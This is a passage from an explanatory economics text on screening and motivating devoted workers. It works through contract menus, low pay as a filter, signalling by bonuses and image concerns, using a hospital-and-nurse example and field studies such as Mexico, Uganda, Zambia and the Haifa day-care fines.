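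Over a wide range of cases, a motivated worker then earns less at the mission-oriented firm than the same worker would at the other firm, while doing more work. Pay at the mission-oriented firm also usually rises less steeply with ability, so incentives are weaker. This is consistent with the earlier result, which compared motivated and unmotivated workers at the same firm.

Competition also reduces the distortions because each firm has to separate fewer types. When the two firms are close rivals, both offer the contracts they would offer with full information. The even sorting by ability depends on the assumption that ability and motivation are unrelated. If devoted workers tended to be less able, the mission-oriented firm would end up with less able staff.

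### Screening through the mission

An employer may be unable to specify effort but able to specify what the project is. An aid agency, for example, can decide whether a school it funds will teach religion. Cassar (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Endogenous Project Mission*, models a principal who offers a project mission m and a fixed payment p, with no bonus for results. The agent's payoff is

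p + θG(m)e − C(e),

and the principal's is M(m)e − p. A higher m brings the project closer to what the agent wants, so it raises G and lowers M. All agents want the mission to move in the same direction, but they care about it to different degrees.

A principal who can see the agent's motivation, θ, but cannot contract on effort moves the mission towards the agent's ideal to get more effort, much as in Besley and Ghatak's extension. If θ is hidden, a more motivated agent can pretend to care less and demand more money. The principal therefore moves the mission back towards its own ideal for all but the most motivated agents.

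An agent's payoff rises with θ at the rate G(m)e, so the rent depends on the mission's appeal, G(m), and the agent's effort, e. A principal who can contract on effort reduces each separately. Otherwise, the principal reduces the mission's appeal once to lower the rent at a given level of effort, and again to lower effort itself. Cassar calls this a double distortion.

In an example with numbers that are not Cassar's, m runs from 0 to 1, G = √m, M = 1 − m² and effort costs e²/2. Half the agents have θ = 0.5 and half have θ = 1. A principal who could see θ would set the mission at 0.52 for the less motivated agents and 0.60 for the more motivated ones. When θ is hidden, the principal lowers the first to 0.30 and keeps the second at 0.60. Both types pay for the right to run the project, 0.04 for the less motivated and 0.18 for the more motivated. The principal earns 0.485 on average, compared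 with 0.460 from the best single contract.

The principal does not exclude agents with low motivation, because an agent who can choose zero effort never needs compensation for work. Even an agent with θ = 0 therefore costs nothing to keep. If the contract specified effort, the principal would have to pay such an agent for it, and the payment might exceed what the agent was worth. Cassar's result requires that the principal value the mission enough to want more effort even after allowing for rents. It also requires that the agents have poor alternatives. In the numerical example, if each agent could get 0.2 elsewhere, the principal would do better contracting only with the more motivated one.

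When several agents compete, the principal can get the same outcome from a scoring auction. Each bidder proposes a mission and a price, and the bid with the highest score wins. The score is the principal's own valuation of the bid minus a penalty that grows as the mission approaches the bidder's ideal. This penalty reproduces the double distortion, and the most motivated bidder wins.

Aid agencies use scoring auctions. Cassar cites a study by Huysentruyt of 457 contracts that Britain's Department for International Development awarded between 1998 and 2003. Non-profit bidders scored 4 to 6 percentage points lower than for-profit ones on compliance with the department's terms, and their prices were about 60% lower. The model predicts this if non-profits care more about the mission, though they may simply have lower costs. Cassar notes that the pattern does not show that the department used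 the best scoring rule.

### Why these menus separate the types

When contracts specify workloads, the hospital wants more work from the more motivated nurse, and she minds extra work less. The workload it wants and the workload it can get her to accept therefore both rise with θ. When effort was hidden and contracts offered bonuses, by contrast, the hospital wanted to give the more motivated nurse a smaller bonus, but she would always choose the larger one.

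Cassar shows that a menu of contracts can separate agents by motivation even when the principal cannot observe effort. The principal must be able to observe the mission, and must prefer to give more motivated agents a better-matched one. Cassar assumes conditions that guarantee this preference, mainly that a better-matched mission raises effort much more for agents who care more.

In Cassar's model, limited liability can also prevent a menu from working, because the motivated agent has to give up pay for a more appealing mission. If payments in the numerical example could not fall below zero, the principal would choose a mission of 0.45 for both agents, and a single contract would again be best. The menu of workloads avoids this problem because both nurses receive positive pay.

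A court or an auditor must also be able to check whatever the contract specifies, and motivation must affect how much the agent minds it. Hours are easy to check. But a menu based on hours identifies the nurses who mind long hours least, and the hospital learns about their bedside care only if the same motivation explains both.

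## How the level of pay changes who takes the job

The case for a single contract assumed that every nurse would take the job at the minimum wage. Nurses with good alternatives will turn down a poorly paid job unless they get something else out of it, so the level of pay affects who works on the ward as well as how hard they work. A hospital that cannot tell how motivated applicants are might therefore keep pay low to deter those who want the job only for the money.

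### Low pay as a filter

This example again has hidden effort and a bonus for success, with π = 0.6 and applicants equally likely to have θ = 0 or θ = 0.2. If each applicant could get 0.125 elsewhere, the unmotivated nurse (θ = 0) needs a bonus of 0.5 to take the job and the motivated nurse (θ = 0.2) needs 0.3, as in the baseline model.

If the hospital pays 0.5, it can hire whoever applies. It keeps 0.1 from each success and gets average effort of 0.6, so it earns 0.06 per post. If it pays 0.3, only motivated nurses accept. Each of them puts in effort of 0.5 and earns the hospital 0.15, but half the posts stay empty, so the hospital earns an average of 0.075 per post.

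| Bonus | Who accepts | Average effort of those hired | Successes per post | Hospital's payoff per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both types | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 0.3 | Motivated nurses only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

The hospital prefers the lower bonus because the filter saves it money, but patients do not get better care. The staff are more devoted on average, yet they work less hard than they would under the larger bonus, which would have raised the motivated nurse's effort to 0.7.

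If the hospital could see θ, it would offer each nurse the smallest bonus she would accept and earn 0.1 per post. Because it can't, it now loses a quarter of that payoff, compared with 2% when the nurses had poor alternatives. A menu of contracts helps a little here, as one would expect from Gottlieb and Moreira's supplement. The hospital could attract both types by offering one contract with a bonus of about 0.48 and another with a bonus of 0.44 and a wage of about 0.03. It would then earn 0.061 per post, which is still less than it earns by turning the unmotivated nurses away.

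### When the filter costs too much

The lower bonus has a small advantage that is easily reversed. The hospital does better to pay 0.5 and fill every post if each empty post costs it more than 0.03, perhaps because it has to close a bed. The same is true if it values success at more than about 0.64 instead of 0.6, or if fewer than 38% of applicants are motivated.

A larger pool of applicants has the opposite effect. If two nurses consider each post, the chance that at least one of them is motivated is 75%, and the hospital earns 0.1125 per post with the lower bonus. It still earns 0.06 with the higher bonus, because it has to pick between the two nurses at random. Low pay therefore suits an employer with many potential applicants and no urgent need to fill the post.

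### Advertising a wage

Delfgaauw and Dur (2007), in *Signaling and screening of workers' motivation*, examine this trade-off for a firm that advertises a single job. Workers differ in how much they enjoy the work but have equally good alternatives. Each worker sees the advertisement with some probability, and applying takes time and effort. The firm pays a fixed wage in the main version of the model. A more motivated worker produces more and will accept a lower wage.

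Raising the advertised wage makes the firm more likely to fill the job, because less motivated workers now apply too. The firm also pays more to workers who would have applied at the lower wage. If it cannot tell applicants apart and picks one at random, the worker it hires is also less motivated on average.

An invented example shows how much this last cost can matter. One nurse is worth 70 to a hospital and would take the job for 10. Another is worth 46 and would take it for 20. Each has an even chance of seeing the advertisement, and the cost of applying is negligible. At a wage of 10, the hospital hires the first nurse half the time and earns 30 on average. At a wage of 20, it fills the job three times out of four and earns an average of 31.5 if it can recognize the more motivated nurse, or 28.5 if it cannot. The hospital should therefore pay the higher wage only if it can judge motivation.

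The best wage is usually higher than the lowest that anyone would accept. Delfgaauw and Dur contrast their model with Handy and Katz's 1998 model, in which a non-profit commits to a wage so low that only motivated people apply. That works if the employer can count on a very large pool of applicants of every type. A firm that cannot be sure the most devoted worker has seen its advertisement should pay enough to attract somewhat less devoted workers as well.

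### Why applicants hide their motivation

An interview may not reveal which nurse is devoted, because in Delfgaauw and Dur's model a devoted applicant has a reason to seem indifferent. The firm has all the bargaining power, so once it learns how much she enjoys the work, it will offer her the lowest wage she would accept. The more she enjoys the work, the lower that wage is, although she produces more. The 2005 contract also gives nurses a reason to hide their θ when they have good alternatives, because it cuts a nurse's bonus by exactly that amount.

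A motivated worker may not apply for the job. By the time the firm makes its offer, she has already spent the effort of applying, and the offer will not compensate her for it. If the firm can see her motivation, she expects the job to leave her only as well off as her alternative would, before counting the effort of applying, so she does not apply.

If the firm cannot see motivation, applicants drop out one group at a time. The firm will never offer more than the least motivated applicant needs to accept the job, so that applicant cannot recover the cost of applying and withdraws. The next least motivated applicant is then in the same position and withdraws too, and this continues until nobody is left. Unlike in George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, where bad cars drive out good ones, the most motivated workers leave here because the least motivated have already left.

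The firm can keep applicants from hiding their motivation by committing to a minimum wage in the advertisement. If a hospital promises to pay at least 20 to whoever it hires, a devoted nurse no longer loses money by revealing that she would work for 10, and the hospital will prefer her to a less devoted rival. Delfgaauw and Dur show that if applicants can credibly reveal their motivation, they all then do so, and the firm sets the same wage as it would if it could see motivation directly.

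The interview therefore works only if the employer commits not to use the answers to cut pay. It also requires evidence of motivation, such as a record of past work, because anyone can claim to be devoted. Advertising a wage that depends on motivation wouldn't solve the problem, because no court could check whether the employer had paid the right amount.

Delfgaauw and Dur derive the testable prediction that wages should rise more steeply with experience in sectors where motivation matters. Older workers' employment histories contain some evidence of how motivated they are, so employers have less need to use low pay to discourage the unmotivated among them.

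### Whether badly paid nurses are good nurses

*The economics of vocation* (Heyes, 2005) gives the best-known version of the argument for low pay, to explain why a badly paid nurse is a good nurse. In the model, a nurse with a vocation gives better care than any contract could enforce, and she gets a non-monetary benefit v from the job. Potential nurses differ in what they could earn elsewhere. Someone without a vocation applies if the wage exceeds what she could earn elsewhere, and someone with a vocation applies if the wage plus v exceeds it.

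In a simple example, outside pay is spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of all potential nurses have a vocation, and v is 0.2. At a wage of 0.2, 40% of those with a vocation and 20% of the others apply, so two-thirds of applicants have a vocation. At a wage of 0.6, 80% and 60% apply, and the proportion of applicants with a vocation falls to 57%. Heyes proves that this proportion also falls as the wage rises for a broad class of distributions of outside pay.

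However, the number of applicants with a vocation doubles over the same range. A higher wage reduces their share of the pool without driving any of them away. If the hospital can recognize a vocation even roughly, it may prefer the larger pool, and Heyes accepts that raising pay becomes easier as vocation becomes easier to observe.

Heyes also proposes a way to attract devoted nurses without cutting pay. In the model, these nurses value only the time they spend with patients, so replacing some administrative work with time at the bedside makes the job more attractive to them and makes no difference to other nurses. An employer that ignored this effect would give nurses too much administrative work.

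Heyes's formal conclusion, which is milder than the subtitle, is that nurses should earn less than an analysis that ignored vocation would recommend. That could still be more than they earn now. Nelson and Folbre (2006), in *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse*, took Heyes to be arguing that nurses' wages should be kept low. One of their objections was that a pay rise can strengthen nurses' motivation if they take it as recognition of their work. Fedele (2015), in *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses*, replied that this is a fair point about existing nurses, but that Heyes was writing about who enters the profession.

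Fedele's own objection is more damaging. Heyes assumes that a person with a vocation for nursing gets no comparable satisfaction from any other job. But someone who wants to help people in need could also become a social worker or school counsellor. If those jobs offer the same satisfaction, she has no reason to accept less money for nursing.

In the filter example, suppose that the motivated nurse's alternative job pays a bonus of 0.5 and also gives her the same 0.2 from each success. That job is then worth 0.245 to her, and she too will turn the hospital down unless it offers a bonus of 0.5, so a bonus of 0.3 would attract nobody. The filter depends on how much more a person values this job than the next best one, and a very devoted person may value several jobs equally.

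Fedele cites mixed evidence on whether nurses are like this. Nurses in an Estonian survey most often said that they enjoyed the work, which fits Heyes's account, while the job's match with their personal values came third. Fedele nevertheless concluded in the 2015 draft that high wages attract able and motivated people, but in the published version of 2018 claimed only to have derived conditions under which they do.

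Fedele also cites a study by Propper and Van Reenen on how nurses' pay affects patients. Regulated pay for nurses hardly varies across the United Kingdom, but other wages vary more, so nursing pays relatively well in some places and badly in others. Where it paid relatively well, hospitals attracted better nurses and fewer patients died after emergency admission for a heart attack. The study did not separate skill from devotion, but the net effect of better relative pay was good for these patients.

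### When skill matters as well

Low pay may drive away skilled nurses, who usually have better-paid alternatives. *The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation* (Barigozzi and Raggi, 2013) studies employers that pay everyone the same wage and can observe neither skill nor motivation. A worker takes the job if the wage plus the value she puts on the vocation at least equals what her skill would earn elsewhere.

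The effect of a pay rise depends on how skill and motivation are related. Suppose an unskilled nurse could earn 20 elsewhere and a skilled one 30. The table illustrates Barigozzi and Raggi's three cases with invented numbers, each with two types of nurse.

| Nurses in the market | Lowest wage each accepts | Effect of raising the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled with motivation worth 5; skilled with none | 15; 30 | Adds skilled but unmotivated nurses |
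| Unskilled with no motivation; skilled with motivation worth 5 | 20; 25 | Adds skilled and motivated nurses |
| Unskilled with no motivation; skilled with motivation worth 15 | 20; 15 | Adds unskilled and unmotivated nurses |

If skilled people tend to be less motivated, the employer faces a trade-off between skill and motivation. If they tend to be more motivated, the effect of higher pay depends on whether outside pay or motivation rises faster with skill. When outside pay rises faster, the best candidates are the most expensive to hire, so higher pay improves both skill and motivation. When motivation rises faster, the best candidates are willing to work for the least, and higher pay worsens both by attracting people who are less skilled and less motivated.

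Barigozzi and Raggi use the three cases to explain why studies of pay and quality disagree. The real income of Italian legislators grew by 3.8% a year between 1985 and 2004 while their education level fell, but better-paid local politicians in Italy and Brazil were more educated. Fedele mentions a study of the European Parliament, where a 2009 reform raised members' pay by an average of 200% per national delegation and the new members had attended less selective universities. The theory is consistent with all of these findings, so none of them tests it unless somebody separately measures how skill and motivation are related.

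Barigozzi and Raggi offer some evidence of a positive relationship between skill and motivation, from a 2007 survey of workers in Italian social cooperatives. But their model predicts a positive relationship among people who have taken the job even if the two traits are unrelated in the population, because at a given wage, skilled people accept only if they are highly motivated, while unskilled people accept either way.

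If a non-profit firm pays less than a for-profit one, its staff may be more devoted, less able or both. In *Competition Between For-Profit and Non-Profit Firms* (2016), Barigozzi and Burani show that a non-profit firm at a competitive disadvantage pays less because motivated workers accept less and able workers tend to go elsewhere. A non-profit firm with a competitive advantage can pay more than its rivals.

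### Three recruitment experiments

Surveys of existing staff cannot show who would have applied at a different wage. Three field experiments varied what job seekers read about pay or career prospects and compared the people who applied.

For *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2012), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi worked with the Mexican government, which wanted to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Recruiters advertised the jobs at 106 sites, offering 5,000 pesos a month at 65 sites chosen at random and 3,750 at the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and commitment to public service. The government then grouped eligible applicants by wage and test score and made job offers at random within each group, so that the researchers could also study who accepted.

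*The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary published by the research network J-PAL, reports that applicants at the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of public service motivation, although the filter model predicts a lower score. The high wage raised acceptance of job offers from 42.9% to 58%. Among people offered the low wage, acceptance fell by 2.7 percentage points for every extra ten kilometres between home and work, while distance made almost no difference to those offered the high wage.

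The result on motivation needs some caution, because the applicants answered the questions while trying to get the job, and those at the high-wage sites had more to gain from sounding committed. The experiment also did not measure whether the better-paid recruits did better work.

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found nearly the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a development organization, was recruiting women as community health promoters, a new position that villagers knew little about. The 2012 experiment varied the monthly earnings that candidates could expect in 315 new microfinance groups. One part tested how the earnings figure affected 6,845 women's views of the job, and another tested how it affected who applied among 4,863 potential candidates.

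Higher expected earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill the post. But candidates also took high earnings as a sign that the job did less good for the community, which discouraged the most socially motivated from applying. This loss mattered because Deserranno found that socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested career prospects instead of pay in Zambia, where the government was creating a new position of community health assistant. Recruitment materials in some districts emphasized the career that the job could lead to, while in the others they emphasized benefits to the community, according to the working paper *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*. Everyone hired then had the same career incentives, so any difference in performance came from who had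 applied, as the International Growth Centre's *Recruiting and motivating community health workers* explains.

Ashraf and colleagues found that the career message attracted applicants who were less prosocial on average, but that this difference appeared only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants were just as prosocial as the others, and they got the jobs. They provided more services, brought more people into health facilities and improved health in their areas, cutting child malnutrition by 25%. The effects could be large partly because there were so few staff to begin with. In the average community, two new assistants increased the number of health workers by 133%.

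### Why the results differ

In a 2018 presentation, *Institutions, State Capabilities, and Development*, Dal Bó and Finan concluded from the experiment in Mexico that there is no "real tension between smarts and vocation". The one in Uganda shows that this isn't a general rule. The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results, but no one has varied these one at a time.

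One difference is what candidates learned from the offer. In Heyes's model, a higher wage adds less devoted applicants but never discourages a devoted one. In Uganda, a higher earnings figure discouraged some devoted candidates because it changed what they believed about the job. In the nurse model's terms, a larger b lowered the θ that a devoted candidate expected to have. Deserranno argued on the World Bank's development blog that pay can have this effect when candidates know little about a job. The Mexican and Zambian jobs were also new, so novelty alone can't explain the difference. But the Mexican agents were to work for a federal programme in deprived areas, so a higher salary may have been less likely to make candidates doubt its purpose.

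The populations may also have differed. The Mexican findings fit Barigozzi and Raggi's case in which skilled people are also more motivated and cost more to hire. Applicants reported an average previous wage of 4,276 pesos, between the two advertised wages, so the lower offer probably put off many people with good alternatives.

How the employer chooses among applicants also matters. The more attractive offer made the applicant pool less prosocial in some respect in both Uganda and Zambia, but in Zambia the selection process picked talented people who were no less prosocial. An employer that hired at random from the Zambian pool would have done worse. This agrees with Delfgaauw and Dur's result that a higher wage is safer for a firm that can judge its applicants. The Zambian experiment is weaker evidence about pay itself, because it compared two descriptions of the same job.

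A field experiment in Sierra Leone suggests that recruitment offers may sometimes change little. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report "little movement" from efforts to improve recruitment, but find that community monitoring and financial incentives made a difference.

An employer that can't judge motivation therefore takes a risk whether it sets pay low or high. Low pay may put off both skilled and devoted candidates, as the Mexican results suggest, and high pay may mislead devoted candidates about the job. If Deserranno's explanation is right, the employer can reduce the second risk by telling candidates clearly what the work does for the community before telling them the pay.

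## When agents are unsure what they care about

A nurse new to a ward may not know whether she will find the work worthwhile. The hospital may have a better idea because it has watched many nurses start there, so she can learn something from the pay it offers. Deserranno's candidates in Uganda similarly seem to have read high earnings as a sign that the job did less good. Pay can also change what a nurse's hard work shows about her, to her colleagues or to herself. In both cases, a bonus may reduce the motivation that made low-powered pay attractive.

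### Reading the bonus

In this version of the running example, π = 0.6, the minimum wage is 0 and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, but the hospital can see θ and the nurse cannot. Her effort is therefore the bonus plus her best estimate of θ.

The 2005 contract pays a bonus of 0.3 to a nurse with θ = 0 and 0.2 to a nurse with θ = 0.2. A nurse who knows this can infer her own motivation from her bonus. If the hospital offers her 0.2, she concludes that she will love the job and supplies effort of 0.4. If it offers her 0.3, she concludes that she won't and supplies 0.3. The hospital earns 0.16 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, whatever her real θ, because her effort depends on what she believes θ to be. The hospital would therefore offer every nurse 0.2, and nurses would learn not to infer their motivation from the bonus.

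The 2005 contract does not work here, even though the hospital has all the information the contract requires. If nurses draw no conclusions from the bonus, the hospital does best to pay them all 0.25, the same single bonus as when it could not see θ, and each supplies 0.35. This calculation is only an extension of the baseline model, but it agrees with a general point in Bénabou and Tirole's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003) that a principal's choice of contract reveals nothing if her private information does not directly affect her own payoff and she can predict exactly how the agent will respond.

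In their model, the principal cannot predict how the agent will respond to the bonus, because the agent also has some information, perhaps from friends or from the first few days of work. This makes the bonus informative.

### A rewarding task and a dull one

Suppose the hospital asks a new nurse to telephone discharged patients every week. She either does it properly or not at all. Doing it is worth 40 to the hospital and costs her 40 in effort. Half of such tasks are rewarding (θ = 50) and half are dull (θ = 10). The hospital knows from earlier nurses which kind this is, but the new nurse will not find out for months. If she knew, she would do the rewarding task without a bonus and the dull one for a bonus of 30.

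She does have a hunch, which the hospital can't see. Hunches come in every strength, and encouraging ones are more common when the task is rewarding. (For the numbers below, score the hunch from 0 to 1. The chance of a score below s is s² on a rewarding task and 1 − (1 − s)² on a dull one.)

The hospital cannot pay 30 for dull tasks and nothing for rewarding ones. Nurses would then know that a task without a bonus was rewarding, and they would all do it whatever their hunches, so the hospital would stop paying for dull tasks. It also cannot always pay nothing. Nurses would then learn nothing from the offer, and only one in sixteen would have a hunch good enough to make her do the dull task. The hospital would earn 2.5 on average from that task, but 10 if it paid the bonus.

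The outcome lies in between. The hospital never pays for a rewarding task. For a dull one, it pays 30 in two cases out of three and nothing in the third.

| Task and offer | Nurse's estimate of θ from the offer alone | Nurses who do the task | Hospital's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding, no bonus | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Dull, no bonus | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Dull, bonus of 30 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

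The nurse's estimate was 30 before the offer. Getting a bonus lowers it to 10, and getting none raises it to 40. The hospital is more willing to pay for the dull task because it expects the nurse to have a discouraging hunch about it. Offering money therefore shows that the hospital doubted she would do the work without it. Bénabou and Tirole call this the trust effect. They prove that, with any number of task types, a less attractive task never carries a smaller bonus than a more attractive one.

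The trust effect also weakens incentives. If the nurse knew that the task was dull, the hospital would always pay her 30. Because she doesn't know, the hospital sometimes offers her nothing and hopes she will work anyway, so some dull tasks that are worth doing go undone.

### Effort now and belief later

In the example, the bonus immediately raises the share of nurses who do the dull task from 25% to 100%. An immediate increase in effort holds generally, because if a larger bonus produced no more effort than a smaller one, a principal who understood the situation would offer the smaller one and save the money.

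But a bonus can reduce effort after it ends. If the hospital withdraws the bonus before the nurse can judge the task for herself, she still believes that θ is 10 and stops making the calls. If the hospital had never offered a bonus, a quarter of nurses would still be making them. Agents can also apply the bad news to similar tasks, as when a child whose parents pay for mathematics homework becomes less willing to do physics.

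Bénabou and Tirole argue that the nurse may not quickly learn what the task is like by doing it, because she may be put off trying it and some payoffs become clear only after years.

An employer who pays a bonus once may therefore have to keep paying it. Bénabou and Tirole describe Souvorov's two-period version of the model, in which the bonus for a given type of agent stays the same or rises over time. A principal who expects to deal with the agent again starts with a lower bonus than one who will be gone by the second period. Agents in this version also have a new reason to hide their motivation, since seeming reluctant now may bring a larger bonus later.

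The best-known laboratory evidence comes from the psychologist Edward Deci, who gave students an interesting puzzle and paid only some of them to work on it. Later, when nobody was paid, the students who had never been paid played with the puzzle significantly more than the others and reported more interest in it. This fits the lasting effect, but a randomly assigned payment carries no information about the puzzle, so the explanation works only if the paid students treated it as if it did, perhaps out of habit.

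### When a bonus is good news

If hospitals tend to pay bonuses to people they think well of, a nurse should take a bonus as a sign of the hospital's good opinion. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a manager who moves from a fixed salary to running a new division with performance pay. The performance pay is flattering because it comes with a promotion. A reward that wasn't promised, given after the work is done, can also encourage people, because they learn from it that the work was difficult or that someone valued it.

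Fixed pay can also signal what the employer knows. Suppose the hospital knows how likely the nurse is to succeed. It can offer a generous wage with a small bonus or none. Because this offer would lose money on a nurse who was likely to fail, she can infer that the hospital expects her to succeed. The higher wage can then increase her effort by raising her confidence, whereas in the baseline model a wage above the minimum never increased effort. This does not work when the hospital instead knows how enjoyable the task is, because it gains as much from success on a dull task as on an enjoyable one. A generous wage also attracts people who intend to do very little.

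### What hard work shows about the nurse

In a later model, the agent knows exactly what she values but cares what her behaviour shows. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, study people who choose how much to contribute to a good cause. With the symbols used so far, and v for the value a person puts on money, the payoff from contributing e when each unit earns b is

e(θ + vb) − e²/2 + μE(θ | e, b) − κE(v | e, b).

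The first two terms are familiar. E(θ | e, b) is the estimate of her θ that an observer forms after seeing her effort and her pay, and μ is how much she cares about seeming devoted. The last term contains the observer's estimate of her v, and κ is how much she minds seeming greedy. The more people see what she does, the larger μ and κ are.

People remember what they did more easily than why they did it, so a nurse may later judge what kind of person she is from her past conduct. If she remembers being paid well for a night of careful work, she will see it as weaker evidence that she cares about her patients.

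Her effort reveals only the sum θ + vb. Without a bonus, this is θ alone, and a hard-working nurse must be devoted. With a bonus, she may just want the money. If θ and v are unrelated and normally distributed, the observer attributes to devotion only a fraction

ρ = 1/(1 + s²b²)

of any difference in effort, where s is the standard deviation of v divided by that of θ. The fraction falls as the bonus rises, and it falls faster if people differ more in their love of money. Setting κ to zero for now, average effort is

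m + nb + μ/(1 + s²b²),

where m is the average of θ and n the average of v. The table uses invented values of m = 0.1, n = 1, μ = 0.6 and s = 5.

| Bonus | Effort due to θ | Effort due to money | Effort due to image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
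| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

Any bonus between about 0.08 and 0.52 produces less effort than no bonus at all. In general, a further rise in the bonus reduces total effort when

n < 2μs²b/(1 + s²b²)².

With these values of n and s, this happens at some bonus level only if μ is above about 0.31. Nurses who care less than that about seeming devoted always work harder for more money, but the increase is smaller than it would be if nobody cared about appearances.

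Even a tiny payment can reduce effort if people dislike seeming greedy. Unpaid work is no evidence of how much someone wants money, but once there is a reward, contributing more suggests that the person wants it. In the example, the first small payment lowers effort if κ exceeds just 0.04. For volunteers who give up paid work, the turning point comes at a higher rate, when the reward begins to exceed what their time is worth.

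Image therefore affects the case for low-powered pay in two ways. First, it acts as extra motivation. A hospital that values success at 0.6 would pay no bonus to nurses who already supply 0.7 without one, even if money did nothing to their image. Second, a bonus blurs that image, which matters to people who don't fund the bonus. In the baseline model, patients would always want the hospital to pay more, but here they might prefer no bonus to a moderate one.

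### Who has to know what

The trust effect strengthens the case for low-powered pay most when the employer knows more than the worker and sets each worker's pay individually. If a hospital assesses each new nurse before choosing her bonus, she can infer the hospital's assessment from the bonus. When every nurse with the same job description gets the same bonus, she learns nothing about how she compares with her colleagues. She may still learn something about the job, but people in established occupations already know much of that. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why the harm done by rewards is less disputed in schools than in workplaces. Children know little about their own abilities and keep meeting new tasks.

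A nurse who already knows her motivation, θ, learns nothing about it from a bonus, and a hospital that cannot see θ has nothing to reveal. The trust effect therefore adds little to the case for a small bonus when nurses know their own motivation and the hospital does not, which is the setting where a single contract was best. It matters most when the hospital knows more about a nurse's motivation than she does.

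A standard contract does not prevent the image effect. Everyone in the 2006 model faces the same bonus, and it makes hard work a less clear sign of motivation because workers accept it, not because the employer chose it for them. The size of this effect depends on whether other people can see the effort and know about the pay. A confidential bonus harms a nurse's reputation less, although she knows about it herself.

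### Fines for late parents

The most famous evidence that a financial incentive can backfire comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied parents who collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay behind. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study, also titled *A Fine Is A Price*, six of the ten centres introduced a fine and the other four were a comparison group. The fine was about three dollars for arriving more than ten minutes late, and it ran from the fifth week to the sixteenth.

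After the day-care centres introduced a fine for late pickup, the number of late parents rose significantly, and it did not fall when the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the original arrangement left much unspecified, and that the fine may have changed the parents' information. Parents who had been unsure how seriously the centre took lateness could infer from the fine, about three dollars, that lateness was not a serious matter. This could explain why the change lasted, since parents would still remember what they had learned after the fine was removed.

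In the 2003 model, incentives that a well-informed principal would choose always work in the short run. The immediate rise in lateness need not contradict this, because Gneezy and Rustichini introduced the fine as an experiment, and a fine chosen without regard to what it would reveal can backfire at once. The image model offers another explanation, that a parent who pays for lateness no longer shows much goodwill by being punctual. The study does not distinguish between the two explanations.

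Fines had the opposite effect in Asnières-sur-Seine, a suburb of Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 municipal leisure centres in January 2013. In *La construction d’une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found that late pickups fell by nearly 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They attribute the difference from Haifa to how the town introduced the fines. It had consulted parents, and it justified the policy by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by its cost. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases. On this account, parents took the policy as a sign that lateness was serious.

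That explanation is plausible, but the study compares one year with the next without a comparison group. Lateness was also rare to begin with, at roughly 0.6% of pickups. Even if the fines caused the whole fall in lateness, the design can't show which of their features mattered.

An attempt to replicate the Haifa result by survey also failed. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) reported that fines deterred respondents, with very little sign that they crowded out social motives. Respondents returned to their original behaviour once the fines ended. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a survey is not a field experiment, and people may not predict well how they would behave with a child waiting. Still, the Haifa study alone does not support a general rule that fines or bonuses backfire.

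### Payment for blood and for charity

Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment that gives the image model some more direct support. In it, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme. Some were offered nothing, some about seven dollars, and some the same sum with the option of giving it to a cancer charity.

| Offer | Women who agreed | Men who agreed |
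|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% | 28% |
| Payment of about $7 | 30% | 37% |
| Payment, with the option to donate it | 53% | 33% |

Participation rose among men who were offered payment, but the rise was not statistically significant. Among women, payment cut participation sharply, and the option of giving the money away restored it. Bénabou and Tirole explain the pattern by supposing that women care more about appearing caring, to others or to themselves. Greater generosity alone could explain why more women would agree without payment, but not why payment would put them off. But this explanation came after the result, and the experiment did not measure concern for image. Each of the six groups also had only about 40 people.

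In 2009, Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested the role of image by having participants do a simple task that raised money for charity, either in private or in public. Some participants also earned money for themselves, and this personal payment was less effective in public. Of these findings, this one supports the image model most strongly, because payment can lower other people's opinion of a participant only if they are watching. It also suggests that the problem is smaller for work that nobody watches, such as a nurse's night rounds, unless the nurse's opinion of herself matters as much as other people's.

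### Employees who think about their purpose

An employer could also help workers find out what they care about without using pay. In their review *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, Cassar and Meier (2018) describe an experiment in which online workers labelled images of cells. Those who were told in a sentence that they were helping researchers identify tumours were more likely to take the job and labelled more images.

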